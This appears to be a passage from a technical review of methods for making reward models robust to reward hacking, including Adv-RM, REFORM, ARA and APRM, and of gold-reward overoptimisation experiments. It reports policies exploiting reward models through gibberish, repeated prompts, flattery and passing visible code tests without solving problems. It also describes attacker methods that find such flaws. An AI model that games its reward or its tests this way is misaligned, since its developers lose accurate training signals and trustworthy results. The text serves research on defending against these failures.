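| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | No punctuation |

By human judgement, synonym swaps and over-trained policies succeeded only 13% to 24% of the time, so Adv-RM's advantage is far larger than sampling error. The exact rates are less certain, because with standard errors of 5 to 6 points, the figures of 83% and 79% could each be off by about 10 points. Even 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 94%.

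The AI judges agree with people on two of the targets, but on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, Llama 405B counted only 24% of the attacks as successful. Bukharin and colleagues point out that an attack can fool the AI judge too, which would hide its success. A judge could easily miss a patch of gibberish in a long answer. The scoring rule may also lower the figure, because an attack counted as successful only if the judge preferred the normal answer in both orders of presentation.

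The three weaknesses also differ in severity. Repeating the prompt gives the user no new information, while an answer without punctuation may still contain the right information.

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was also the best of the ten models that Luo and colleagues compared, agreeing with Claude Sonnet 4 on 91.6% of the disputed pairs. Yet people judged every sampled attack on it successful. The disputed pairs came from existing language models that had not been trained to fool a reward model.

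Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks written for one reward model seldom worked on another. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly, and attacks on either Nemotron model didn't work on the other. This is partly a result of the method, since two of the three attackers learned to write answers that Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward scores very low, and those answers could hardly fool it. Even so, developers can't count on attacks on one reward model to expose the flaws of another, and may have to train an attacker for each.

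### Retraining on 1,000 attacks

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues turn each attack that passes the filter into a preference pair. The chosen answer comes from the starting policy and must score above that policy's average for the prompt. The attack answer is the rejected one. The repair then takes four steps:

1. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data.
2. Train a new reward model from scratch on the combined data.
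3. Train an attacker against the new model and add its successful attacks to the data.
4. Train the reward model from scratch once more.

In every added pair, the target wrongly scores the attack answer above the chosen one. In the invented example, the ordinary answer scores 0.5 and the answer with gibberish scores 0.6. The Bradley–Terry loss on this pair is 0.74, slightly above the 0.69 for a tie, and training lowers it by reversing the order of the two scores.

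Nobody checks the new labels, so their accuracy depends on the attack's success rate. In the synthetic setting, that rate was high enough for most labels to be right. If attacks on another model succeeded only 79% of the time, as they did against Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, about a fifth of the added pairs could have a wrong label or contain two equally good answers.

The researchers stopped after two rounds, when the attacker no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the repaired models also took longer to start reward hacking. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%. The largest change was a gain of 2.9 points on hard chat, while ordinary chat fell by 1.1 points. The researchers used RewardBench scores to choose which training checkpoints to keep, so the benchmark isn't an independent test, but the results show little sign that the repair harmed ordinary judging.

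Adding many more attacks made the results worse. In the synthetic setting, policies did best when the reward model had trained on about 1,000 attacks. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks are too similar, so training on more of them leads to overfitting. This is plausible, since reinforcement learning tends to settle on a trick that works and repeat it. If they are right, collecting more attacks from the same attacker is unlikely to help, and developers would need attackers that find different tricks.

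The method also triples the computation required. Training a conventional reward model takes 32 GPU-hours on A100 chips and training a policy takes 192, for a total of 224. Each round of Adv-RM adds 192 GPU-hours for the attacker and 32 for the new reward model. Two rounds bring the total to 672 GPU-hours, not counting a second reward model if the developer has to train one.

### Errors that both reward models share

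Adv-RM can't find an error that both reward models make to the same degree. Suppose that both give long answers an undeserved bonus of b. The gap between their scores doesn't change, so a long answer looks no more suspicious than a short one. The attacker's actual reward changes by

b − λb = −(λ − 1)b.

With λ at 10, a 1-point bonus from both models lowers the attacker's reward by 9 points, so the attacker learns to avoid flaws the models share. These can include superficial cues, which two models trained on the same preference data would both learn. In the synthetic setting, where the models differed only in the order of their data, they probably shared most systematic errors.

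Afrin and Shihab prove a more general limit. They write each model's error on an answer as a shared part c plus an individual part u, with the parts independent of one another. For J models whose individual errors have the same variance,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

average disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) × Var(u).

Here disagreement is the variance of the models' scores for an answer. The shared part of their error doesn't appear in the second formula, so models can agree closely on a badly wrong score. Other statistics of the scores can't recover it either, because the scores would be the same if the true quality of some answers were lower and every model's error on them were higher by the same amount. Detecting a shared error therefore requires outside evidence, such as human verdicts or a program that checks answers.

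Their measurements suggest that shared errors are common. In one audit, averaging four models reduced the error only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would. This may overstate the overlap, because the audit used another learned model as a substitute for true quality. Afrin and Shihab also prove that any noise in that substitute looks like an error shared by all the models.

Using more varied models helps but doesn't fully prevent exploitation. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that groups of reward models with different pretraining seeds generalised better than groups that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Even the more varied groups shared some errors, which policies exploited. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same problem with models from different developers. A policy trained on the average verdict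 of Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models still collapsed late in training, apparently after finding tricks that worked on all of them.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used Adv-RM as a baseline, and it did worse than their own method against flattery and cheating on code tests. They argue that this is because the two reward models share biases. That explanation fits the formula, but they don't measure how much the biases overlap.

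### Resisting the same attacker and resisting a new one

Bukharin and colleagues train a new attacker after each repair, which is a better test than scoring the old attacks again. A reward model could learn to reject every stored answer that repeats the prompt word for word, yet still give a high score to one that repeats it with slight changes. An attacker trained against the repaired model can find that variation.

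But each new attacker starts from the same model and uses the same reward formula and search method, so it is likely to explore the same kinds of answers. Suppose a reward model has 100 weaknesses and this attacker can find 30 of them. Once training has repaired those 30, the attacker's success rate is zero even though the other 70 remain, so a rate of zero doesn't show that the reward model has no weaknesses left.

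The attacker can also fail for reasons unrelated to the reward model's quality. It may need more training steps or a different λ. If developers train both reward models on the added pairs, the two may agree more closely, even where both are wrong, leaving the attacker less disagreement to find.

Testing a repaired model against an attacker that searches differently provides stronger evidence, since the model wasn't trained on that attacker's outputs. Tamber and colleagues point out that the Adv-RM study didn't test its repaired models against standard attacks such as word swaps. This matters because, in their own experiments, training protected best against the kind of edit used in training.

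The gibberish attack of Zhang and colleagues would be a harder test. Their attacker is also trained by reinforcement learning, but it needs no second reward model. It writes ordinary text, then a fixed rule destroys the meaning by replacing each token with another before the target scores the result. The answer is almost certain to be bad, so the attacker can be trained just to maximise the target's score. Under one such rule, the attacker's answers beat GPT-5's 1.1% of the time before training and every time after it. Because the attack doesn't rely on disagreement between reward models, it can also expose errors they share.

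Later defences also change the attacker. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) use the reward model itself to guide the search. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) keeps training the attacker alongside the model it attacks.

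## Guided decoding and attackers that keep learning

Adv-RM needs reinforcement learning to train its attacker, and it needs a second reward model to identify bad answers. Pathmanathan and Huang's method, REFORM, avoids both. It starts from a policy that reliably writes good answers, or one that reliably writes bad ones, and uses the reward model's scores to choose each token. The choice of policy is meant to determine whether the answer is good, while the scores steer the policy towards answers that the reward model misjudges.

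### Choosing tokens that mislead the reward model

To find good answers that score too low, REFORM takes the five tokens that the good policy considers most likely to come next. The reward model scores the unfinished answer with each of them added. REFORM then picks the token t with the lowest value of

r(x, answer so far + t) − α ln π(t),

where π(t) is the policy's probability for the token and α sets the weight on fluency. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so subtracting it penalises unlikely tokens. When Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, first described the method, they printed a plus sign, which would favour unlikely tokens. Pathmanathan and Huang printed the correct minus sign in a 2026 workshop version. Their code also favours likely tokens, although it adds probabilities instead of logarithms and samples from the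 result.

Suppose a refusal so far reads "I can't help with that because it is", and α is 0.5. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Next token | Probability | Reward score | With minus sign | With plus sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dangerous | 0.55 | 2.0 | 2.30 | 1.70 |
| illegal | 0.25 | 1.8 | 2.49 | 1.11 |
| DANGEROUS | 0.08 | −0.5 | 0.76 | −1.76 |
| against | 0.05 | 1.5 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| daNGErus | 0.02 | −0.9 | 1.06 | −2.86 |

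With the minus sign, REFORM picks "DANGEROUS", which the reward model dislikes but a reader understands. The plus sign would select the garbled word.

Pathmanathan and Huang look for bad answers that score too high by training a policy on the same preference data with the labels flipped. Their method, REFORM, then picks the token with the highest value of r + α ln π(t).

The reward model was trained on complete answers, so using it to score unfinished ones is an approximation. The exact method would average the final score over every way of finishing the answer, which is impossible in practice. With the approximation, a 512-token answer requires 2,560 reward-model scores.

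### Selecting, filtering and retraining

REFORM applies this search only to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest Bradley–Terry loss, which are the pairs the reward model already ranks correctly by the widest margin. Pathmanathan and Huang choose them because their earlier work found that low-loss examples strongly influence what a reward model learns.

When the chosen answer leads by 5 points, the slope of the loss is only 0.007, so the pair hardly affects a trained model. But a wide margin makes it more likely that the original label is right, and a variant that reverses that margin exposes a large error. Comparing the selected pairs with a random 5% would show whether the selection matters.

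The reward model fails when it scores a steered version of the chosen answer below the original rejected answer, or a steered version of the rejected answer above the original chosen one. Each steered answer that causes a failure is paired with the original answer it should have beaten or lost to, and a new reward model is trained from scratch on both the old and new pairs.

The reported dataset sizes don't make clear how much this filter removed. Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless data grows from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, and PKU BeaverTails, another safety dataset, from 73,907 to 81,297. Each dataset gains almost exactly two new pairs for each selected pair, as if every steered answer had passed. Yet the paper says the search didn't always succeed on rejected answers. The sizes may be upper limits, or the filter may have removed almost nothing.

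On ordinary BeaverTails pairs, retraining the reward model from scratch preserved accuracy much better than fine-tuning the original model on the new pairs alone. The original model was right 68.8% of the time, the retrained one 67.0%, and the fine-tuned one 51.5%, which is close to guessing. Adding a penalty on changes to the model's internal representation during fine-tuning raised accuracy only to 52.3%. On Helpful–Harmless, retraining changed accuracy from 63.3% to 62.7%. With 512 test pairs per dataset, the small losses from retraining could be sampling noise.

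### Tests on four kinds of altered answer

The robustness test used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to alter the chosen answers in the test pairs by padding them or by capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful words. The rejected answers stayed the same. Robustness is measured by the percentage fall in how often the chosen answer wins, so a drop from 60% to 30% is a 50% fall.

Pathmanathan and Huang ran these tests on both datasets with reward models built on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B. REFORM did better on average than both ordinary training and RRM, which used about seven times as many training pairs. They report an average improvement of 35% to 45%, but don't say whether this is a relative reduction or a difference in percentage points. The exception was capitalisation, where robustness declined slightly.

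That exception is surprising because the paper's examples of steered answers include a refusal full of stray capitals. Others are padded or misspelt. The tests therefore resemble some of the training examples, which makes them weaker evidence of transfer to new kinds of perturbation.

Three examples in the paper also show what the measure can miss. One column is labeled "Rejected Reward" but appears to hold the hardened model's scores.

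| Change to the chosen answer | Ordinary model | Hardened model | Hardened model's score for the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 4.6 → −15.4 | 3.8 → 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Repeated harmful words | 3.3 → −8.4 | 3.4 → 8.8 | 2.8 |
| Capitalised harmful words | 1.7 → −0.3 | 2.1 → 1.5 | 1.9 |

The capitalised answer still loses to the rejected one. The repeated words raise the hardened model's score by more than 5 points, when they should leave it unchanged or lower it. The test counts this as a success because the chosen answer wins. A reward model that had learned to favour repetition would do very well on this test, so it also needs pairs where the rejected answer contains the repetition.

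Pathmanathan and Huang argue that a reward model that tolerates such flaws won't spoil a policy, because training keeps the policy close to a starting model that doesn't write them. This argument is reasonable for random capitals but less convincing for padding and repetition, which language models do produce.

### Whether steering keeps a good answer good

REFORM's labels are right only if steering changes an answer's reward score without changing its quality. To check this, two AI judges, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, rate how harmful each answer is from 1 to 5. A steered answer counts as appropriate if its rating stays close to the original's. REFORM was more effective than random changes or rewrites aimed at a named attribute at finding good answers with wrongly low scores, as measured by these ratings and a readability test. The simpler methods also worked for finding bad answers with wrongly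 high scores.

An answer's quality can change even when its harm rating doesn't. In one example, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The chosen answer suggests glitter, and the rejected one suggests dirt and crushed vitamins that might cause an allergic reaction. The steered "good" answer is a rambling, misspelt refusal, which is harmless but unhelpful, since the question has a harmless answer. A pair that marks this refusal as chosen could teach the reward model to favour needless refusals.

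Keeping only the five most likely tokens limits the damage. With ten or more, the search found more bad answers with high scores, but the text became less readable. The assumption is also weaker in a version of REFORM that saves compute by replacing the specially trained policies with an ordinary one steered by a reward model. If that is the reward model under attack, its errors can affect which answers count as good. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest asking people to label the steered answers before training on them, which would catch cases like the shampoo refusal.

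### A detector that guards the reward model

REFORM repairs the reward model by changing its training data. Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), which Beigi and colleagues first posted in February 2026, instead adds a detector and leaves the reward model unchanged. A policy called the Hacker learns to exploit the reward model, while a small network called the Auditor learns to recognise the exploits. The Auditor takes the reward model's internal representation of the answer just before the final score, rather than the text itself, and outputs A, the estimated probability that the answer is genuinely good.

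The Hacker trains by reinforcement learning on

r(x, y) + 0.5 ln A,

minus a KL penalty. An answer that the Auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine loses 0.05 points, and one it considers 10% likely loses 1.15. The Hacker therefore gains most from exploits that the Auditor misses.

The Auditor's good examples are chosen answers from the preference data, checked against a measure of the task. Its bad examples come from the Hacker, but some high-scoring Hacker answers may be good. Beigi and colleagues rank them by

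S = (1 − C) × G.

G is how far the Hacker's answer outscores the chosen one, divided by the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers. C is the cosine between the direction from the rejected answer to the chosen one and the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's, both in the reward model's internal representation. If the rejected, chosen and Hacker answers score 1, 3 and 5, G is 1. A Hacker answer with a C of 0.2 then gets 0.8 and is a likely exploit, while one with a C of 0.9 gets only 0.1.

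After this contest, the Auditor stops learning, and an ordinary policy trains on the gated reward

r(x, y) × A^γ,

with γ set to 2 for flattery and length and 3 for code. In a test on answers with similarly high scores, the Auditor gave genuine ones an average of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. Squaring these leaves 79% and 4% of the reward.

This multiplication requires positive scores. If an exploit scores −4 and A is 0.1, the gate raises its reward to −0.4. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so a developer has to rescale them first. The high-scoring answers in the ARA experiments average about 0.9, which suggests that Beigi and colleagues rescaled theirs.

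### How well the guard works

The table shows policies that started from Llama-3.1-8B. Flattery here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and cheating means passing visible code tests without solving the problem.

| Measure | Starting policy | Ordinary reward with KL penalty | Adv-RM | Reward model retrained on Hacker data | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 34.1% | 53.8% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
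| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 261 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheating on code tests | 3.8% | 43.7% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Problems solved on hidden tests | 31.6% | 34.8% | 37.3% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

ARA also had the least flattery, the shortest answers and the least cheating among the trained policies that started from Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Cheating was still almost five times as common as in the starting policy.

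The gain depends on a good detector. When Beigi and colleagues trained an Auditor on randomly chosen bad examples, it ranked a genuine answer above an exploit only 58% of the time, compared with 82% for the full method. With this weak Auditor, the rates of flattery and cheating were 49.2% and 39.6%, only slightly lower than with the KL penalty alone.

Other figures make the detector look better than 82%. Beigi and colleagues report that it wrongly flagged or wrongly passed 4% to 9% of high-scoring answers. A detector with error rates that low would have to rank at least 85% of mixed pairs correctly, so these figures must come from an easier set of answers. The genuine answers also come from the preference dataset while the exploits come from the Hacker, so the Auditor may partly have learned to recognise who wrote an answer. Running the Auditor on good answers written by the Hacker would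 test this.

Another experiment used the Auditor against exploits it hadn't been trained on. The starting rates match Llama-2-7B's, so the first row also includes that model's results with only the KL penalty.

| Auditor trained on | Flattery | Length | Cheating on code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor, KL penalty only | 57.6% | 271 | 47.9% |
| Flattery | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
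| Code | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

An Auditor trained on flattery also protects against length exploits, and vice versa. On code exploits, an Auditor trained on either of these does no better than the KL penalty. Beigi and colleagues describe the transfer to code as weaker but meaningful because they compare it with a policy trained without the penalty.

### Guarding compared with retraining

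Comparing guarding with a reward model retrained on the same Hacker data is useful because it holds the attacks roughly constant. On Llama-3.1-8B, guarding reduced flattery by a further 6.7 points and cheating by 13.9. Beigi and colleagues explain that retraining is a one-time fix that a policy can get around, while the Auditor works continuously.

But the Auditor is frozen during policy training, so the gated reward is a fixed function of the prompt and answer, like a retrained reward model's score. A policy can search both for errors in the same way. Other differences are more likely to explain the gap. The Auditor learned over many rounds against an attacker trying to evade it, and it had an extra loss that groups exploits together and separates them from genuine answers. Without that loss, cheating rose from 18.4% to 26.2%. The retrained reward model went through standard preference fine-tuning,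 and REFORM's results show how badly fine-tuning on only the new pairs can turn out.

Guarding has the advantage that the reward model can keep what it has learned about ordinary answers, but the gate still changes how those answers rank. Among genuine answers with high scores, the rank correlation between the original and gated rewards was only 0.58 to 0.75, where 1 would mean no change in order. A gate on positive scores also can't raise a score that is too low, so it can't fix the undervalued good answers that REFORM searches for. It also needs access to the reward model's internal representations, which a developer using someone else's model through an interface may not have.

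### Training the attacker and the reward model together

In ARA, only the detector learns alongside the attacker. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (APRM), by Juneja, Nathani and Wang, updates the reward model itself. An attacker takes a correct step from a mathematical solution and rewrites it to contain an error. The attacker earns 1 point if the process reward model accepts the wrong step, 0 if the model catches it, and −1 if the rewritten step is still correct. The reward model earns 1 point for a right verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one. The two take turns, each training for five updates while the other stays fixed.

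A set of rules determines whether a rewritten step is wrong by comparing its symbols, numbers and units with those in the original. The rules also require the new step to stay close to the original, so the attacker can't succeed by writing nonsense.

The attacker's errors became subtler during training. In one problem, a die's faces change after the first roll, and the task is to find the chance of rolling a 2 on the second. After 500 training steps, the attacker miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000, it correctly calculated the chances for the two cases as 2/6 and 1/6, but weighted them equally and got 1/4. Weighting them by the probabilities of the cases, 1/3 and 2/3, gives the correct answer of 2/9.

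Juneja and colleagues used the trained reward model to guide four language models on five mathematics benchmarks. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over ReST-MCTS, a process reward model trained on data from a tree search, but some of their printed averages don't match the individual results, which give a gain of about 2.3 points. Scores didn't improve on MATH500, which resembles the training data. They improved most on OlympiadBench, by about 5 points, although the paper's text has a similar figure for another benchmark. The method therefore helped mainly on problems less like those in training.

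APRM beat a version of Adv-RM adapted to score steps by 7 points with one language model and by 22 with another. The adapted baseline used different training data and sometimes did little better than using no reward model, so it may be a poor implementation of the idea. Judging by its name, the "Hard Neg." baseline is probably closer to a test of a fixed set of difficult errors. APRM beat it by 3 and 6 points.

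### Fixed attacks or a continuing contest

A fixed set of adversarial examples covers only the errors of the reward model it was built against. REFORM searches the original model once, so it misses any errors that retraining creates, one of which might be a new preference for repetition. Bukharin and colleagues reduce this problem by attacking again after retraining. Training the attacker and reward model against each other keeps the attacks going throughout training, but coverage still depends on what the attacker can write. APRM's reward model accepted solutions that applied a theorem where its conditions didn't hold, and Juneja and colleagues suspect that their attacker couldn't produce good examples of that mistake. A larger attacker helped more than a larger reward model.

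Contests between two learners are harder to keep stable. In a simple game, one player chooses x to raise the product xy and the other chooses y to lower it. At (0, 0), neither can gain by moving alone. But if both take ordinary gradient steps of size η at the same time, they spiral outward, and each step multiplies their distance from that point by √(1 + η²). With η at 0.1, they are 12 times as far away after 500 steps. APRM dampens this spiraling with an update that also uses the previous gradient, and it rewards both players for keeping their choices varied.

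APRM appears to need both additions. On three benchmarks with GPT-OSS-20B as the solver, it averaged 84.7%, against 81.3% for ReST-MCTS. Its average fell to 80.4% without the reward for variety and to 78.7% without the special update. Unstable adversarial training can therefore do worse than training on fixed data. Juneja and colleagues prove that their game has an equilibrium, but they don't claim that training reaches it.

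A reward model can also become vulnerable again to old attacks once the attacker stops using them. To prevent this, APRM and ARA both mix earlier attacks into training. Cutting ARA's store from 1,000 answers to 250 raised cheating on code from 18.4% to 25.0%. Skipping the initial period in which the Auditor updates on a fixed schedule had about the same effect.

Training against an attacker that keeps learning doesn't have to take much more compute. APRM took 72 GPU-hours to train, compared with 60 for ReST-MCTS. ARA took about 576 GPU-hours (72 hours on eight A40 GPUs). REFORM doesn't train an attacker by reinforcement learning, but it needs the two policies, a search over 5% of the pairs and a full retraining run on about 10% more data. These figures come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods by compute.

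Some methods make the policy the attacker. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) trains a detector alongside a policy that plays chords with a person. The detector learns to tell the policy's music from music in the dataset, and the policy gets a bonus for music that looks real. According to the paper, the changing reward destabilises training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes APO, a method that alternates between updating a language model and its reward model without collecting new human labels at every step.

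The survey warns that two models trained this way may settle on a new, less visible form of reward hacking. It also cites evidence that self-generated rewards often fail to produce a reliable evaluator without outside human preferences. As with Adv-RM's second reward model, more rounds of APRM can't correct a mistake in the rules for deciding which steps are wrong.

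## What happens when a model is trained against a hardened reward model

The hardest out-of-distribution test of a reward model is to train a policy against it, because training pushes the policy towards whatever answers the reward model overrates, including kinds that nobody has thought to check. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, a flaw few developers would have thought to test for. The policy kept apologising because this raised its reward, and training collapsed.

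Most tests of hardened reward models use fixed sets of altered answers or a specially trained attacker. To find out whether these reward models also produce better policies, researchers need a measure of quality other than the reward model's own score.

### The gold-reward experiment

Asking people to judge answers throughout many training runs is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. Their experiment had four steps:

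1. Use a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward, and mark the answer with the higher gold score as chosen in each of 100,000 pairs.
2. Train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs.
3. Optimise a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one of the smaller models, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning.
4. Score the policy's answers with the gold reward as optimisation proceeds.

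The smaller model's score keeps rising, while the gold reward rises at first and later falls. This fall is called over-optimisation. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. The gold reward, measured from the starting policy's average, then follows

best-of-n: d(a − b × d), reinforcement learning: d(a − b × ln d).

Here *a* sets how fast quality rises at first, and *b* sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the curve up to *n* = 60,000.

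The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b, with a height of a²/4b. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is 1 point high and occurs at about n = 150. If hardening the reward model halved b, the peak would be twice as high and occur at about n = 24 million.

Random error alone can't explain the fall. Suppose that each score is true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow a bell curve. An answer that scores s points above average is then better than average by an expected

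s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the gold reward and the reward model's error have equal variances, half of every increase in score is real, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have a different distribution or that another mechanism is involved. Systematic flaws that a policy can exploit would be consistent with this conclusion, and hardening is meant to remove them.

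The KL penalty didn't solve the problem in their experiments. It had much the same effect as stopping training earlier, although they warn that this may depend on training settings. Larger reward models and more preference data did help. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) includes the number of comparisons in its analysis because both the curve and its peak depend on it. This dependence complicates the evidence on hardened reward models, since some train on far more pairs than their baselines. RRM's training set is 3.4 times as large as the original dataset, and Crome's is 3.5 times as large. The constructed pairs probably provide less information than new human comparisons, but a baseline with the same number of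 extra ordinary pairs would show how much of the benefit comes from the kind of pair rather than the number of pairs.

The gold reward can also be wrong. Bukharin and colleagues used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as theirs, which their attacker fooled with gibberish in the middle of long answers. They trained their policies against smaller reward models, so training didn't directly reward the policies for exploiting Nemotron's flaws. But the smaller models learned from Nemotron's labels and may have inherited some of its flaws, which the gold reward wouldn't reveal.

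### Policy results for seven methods

The table compares policies trained or selected with hardened reward models. The length-controlled win rate in the RRM row estimates how often a policy would beat GPT-4 if their answers were equally long. Liu and colleagues compared RRM against ODIN, an earlier method that splits the score into a length part and a quality part.

| Reward model | Optimisation | Policy | Judge | Baseline | Effect |
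|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | Reinforcement learning | Llama-3.1, 8B | Gold reward in one setting, AI judges and a 70B reward model in the other | Ordinary reward model | 2 to 3 times as many steps before decline, little gain in best performance |
| Combined training of Tamber and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Llama-3.1, 8B | Gemini 3 Flash | Untreated reward model | Judge score 0.07 to 0.10 higher, lower KL divergence |
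| Paraphrase penalty | Best-of-64, and fine-tuning on the selected answers | Llama 3, 8B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Same model without the penalty | Wins up to 59% of comparisons |
| RRM | DPO | Gemma-2, 9B | AlpacaEval 2 | Ordinary reward model | Length-controlled win rate of 52.5%, up from 33.5% |
| ODIN | DPO | Gemma-2, 9B | AlpacaEval 2 | Ordinary reward model | Length-controlled win rate of 48.3%, up from 33.5% |
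| Crome | Best-of-32 | Gemma-2, 9B | GPT-4 | Ordinary reward model | 45% wins, 22% losses, 33% ties |
| REFORM | Best-of-16, reinforcement learning and DPO | Mistral, 7B | Gemini | Ordinary reward model | Slightly less harmful answers |

All the effects are in the right direction, but the studies use different policies, judges and amounts of optimisation, so readers can't use the table to rank the methods.

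### A later decline but a similar peak

Bukharin and colleagues first trained policies in the gold-reward setting, with three random seeds per reward model. Policies trained with Adv-RM reached a slightly higher best gold reward than those trained with an ordinary reward model, and showed much less reward hacking afterwards. Adv-RM policies also did at least as well as policies trained with RRM or with either of two ensembles. One ensemble averaged the scores of several reward models, and the other subtracted a penalty for disagreement.

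A second setting used reward models trained on human preferences, and AI judges and Nemotron scored the policies' answers to 128 prompts. With an ordinary reward model, the policy did best after about 80 steps. With Adv-RM, training kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps. RRM was a strong baseline here, but its training was less stable than Adv-RM's.

Under Gao and colleagues' formula, a later decline should come with a higher peak. In their runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grew in proportion to the steps. If a is 1 and b is 0.5 for an ordinary reward model, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = 2.7, with a gold reward of 1.36. If a lower b moves the peak to three times that distance, the gold reward there is 2.63, almost twice as high. Adv-RM's small gain in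 best performance doesn't fit this pattern, though a KL penalty would make the comparison less exact.

A likely reason is that Adv-RM trains on very bad answers. Teaching a reward model to reject gibberish prevents a collapse late in training but does little to help it choose between two good answers, which would raise the peak.

The delay is most useful when developers can't tell when to stop training, because stopping too late does less damage to the policy with Adv-RM. If they had a reliable outside check, they could stop ordinary training at its peak and get almost as good a policy with a third of the compute.

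### Less drift and slightly better answers

Tamber and colleagues trained policies against an untreated reward model and two others hardened with the medium and strong versions of their combined training. They first rescaled each reward model's scores using its mean and spread on the starting policy's answers, so that a given KL coefficient would have a similar effect in every run. Gemini 3 Flash then judged pairs of answers to 1,774 prompts, with each pair presented in both orders. The table shows each 8-billion-parameter policy's average score against the starting model.

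| Reward model | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | +0.29 | +0.21 |
| Medium combined training | +0.34 | +0.32 |
| Strong combined training | +0.34 | +0.32 |

In direct comparisons, policies trained against each hardened model scored higher than the untreated model's policies, by 0.07 at β = 0.01 and 0.10 at β = 0.02. These differences are statistically significant but small. Excluding ties, the hardened models' policies won 52% to 54% of the comparisons.

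Tamber and colleagues interpret the results as a reduction in reward hacking, but the untreated model's results don't look like over-optimisation. If its policy had been over-optimised, a stronger KL penalty should have raised its score by keeping it closer to the starting model. Instead, doubling β lowered the score from 0.29 to 0.21. As judged by Gemini, the policy was probably still improving with further optimisation, and the hardened reward models gave it better guidance at that stage. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how long they would delay a decline.

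The policies trained with hardened reward models also had a lower KL divergence per token from the initial policy. A lower divergence can mean less reward hacking or less learning, since a policy that learned nothing would have a divergence of zero. Less learning is an unlikely explanation here, because the policies with lower divergence also gave slightly better answers.

Even so, drift is a poor measure of hacking. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase its KL divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially. The average KL divergence per token can also fall when a policy writes longer answers full of predictable text, so it is best reported alongside answer length.

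### How much of RRM's gain comes from shorter answers

Liu and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt from Gemma-2-9b-it, used each reward model to pick the best and the worst, and trained Gemma on those pairs with DPO. MT-Bench, in the table, tests two-turn conversations and is scored out of 10.

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average length in characters | MT-Bench |
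|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 | 8.39 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 | 8.31 |
| RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 | 8.44 |

RRM raised the length-controlled win rate by 19.0 points but the ordinary win rate by only 2.2. ODIN, which corrects only for length, raised the length-controlled rate by 14.8 points and scored slightly higher than RRM on MT-Bench. Much of RRM's improvement therefore seems to come from removing the reward for length. RRM had a higher win rate than ODIN on both measures, so it probably helped in other ways too.

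ODIN's results also show that an AI judge can mislead when it shares a reward model's cues. Compared with the ordinary reward model's policy, ODIN's was 14.8 points better when the measure corrected for length and 4.0 points worse when it didn't. A judge that favours long answers penalises a policy for no longer relying on length, the cue the researchers set out to remove. If the judge and the hardened reward model share another cue, such as a preference for lists, the policy's reliance on it can look like an improvement.

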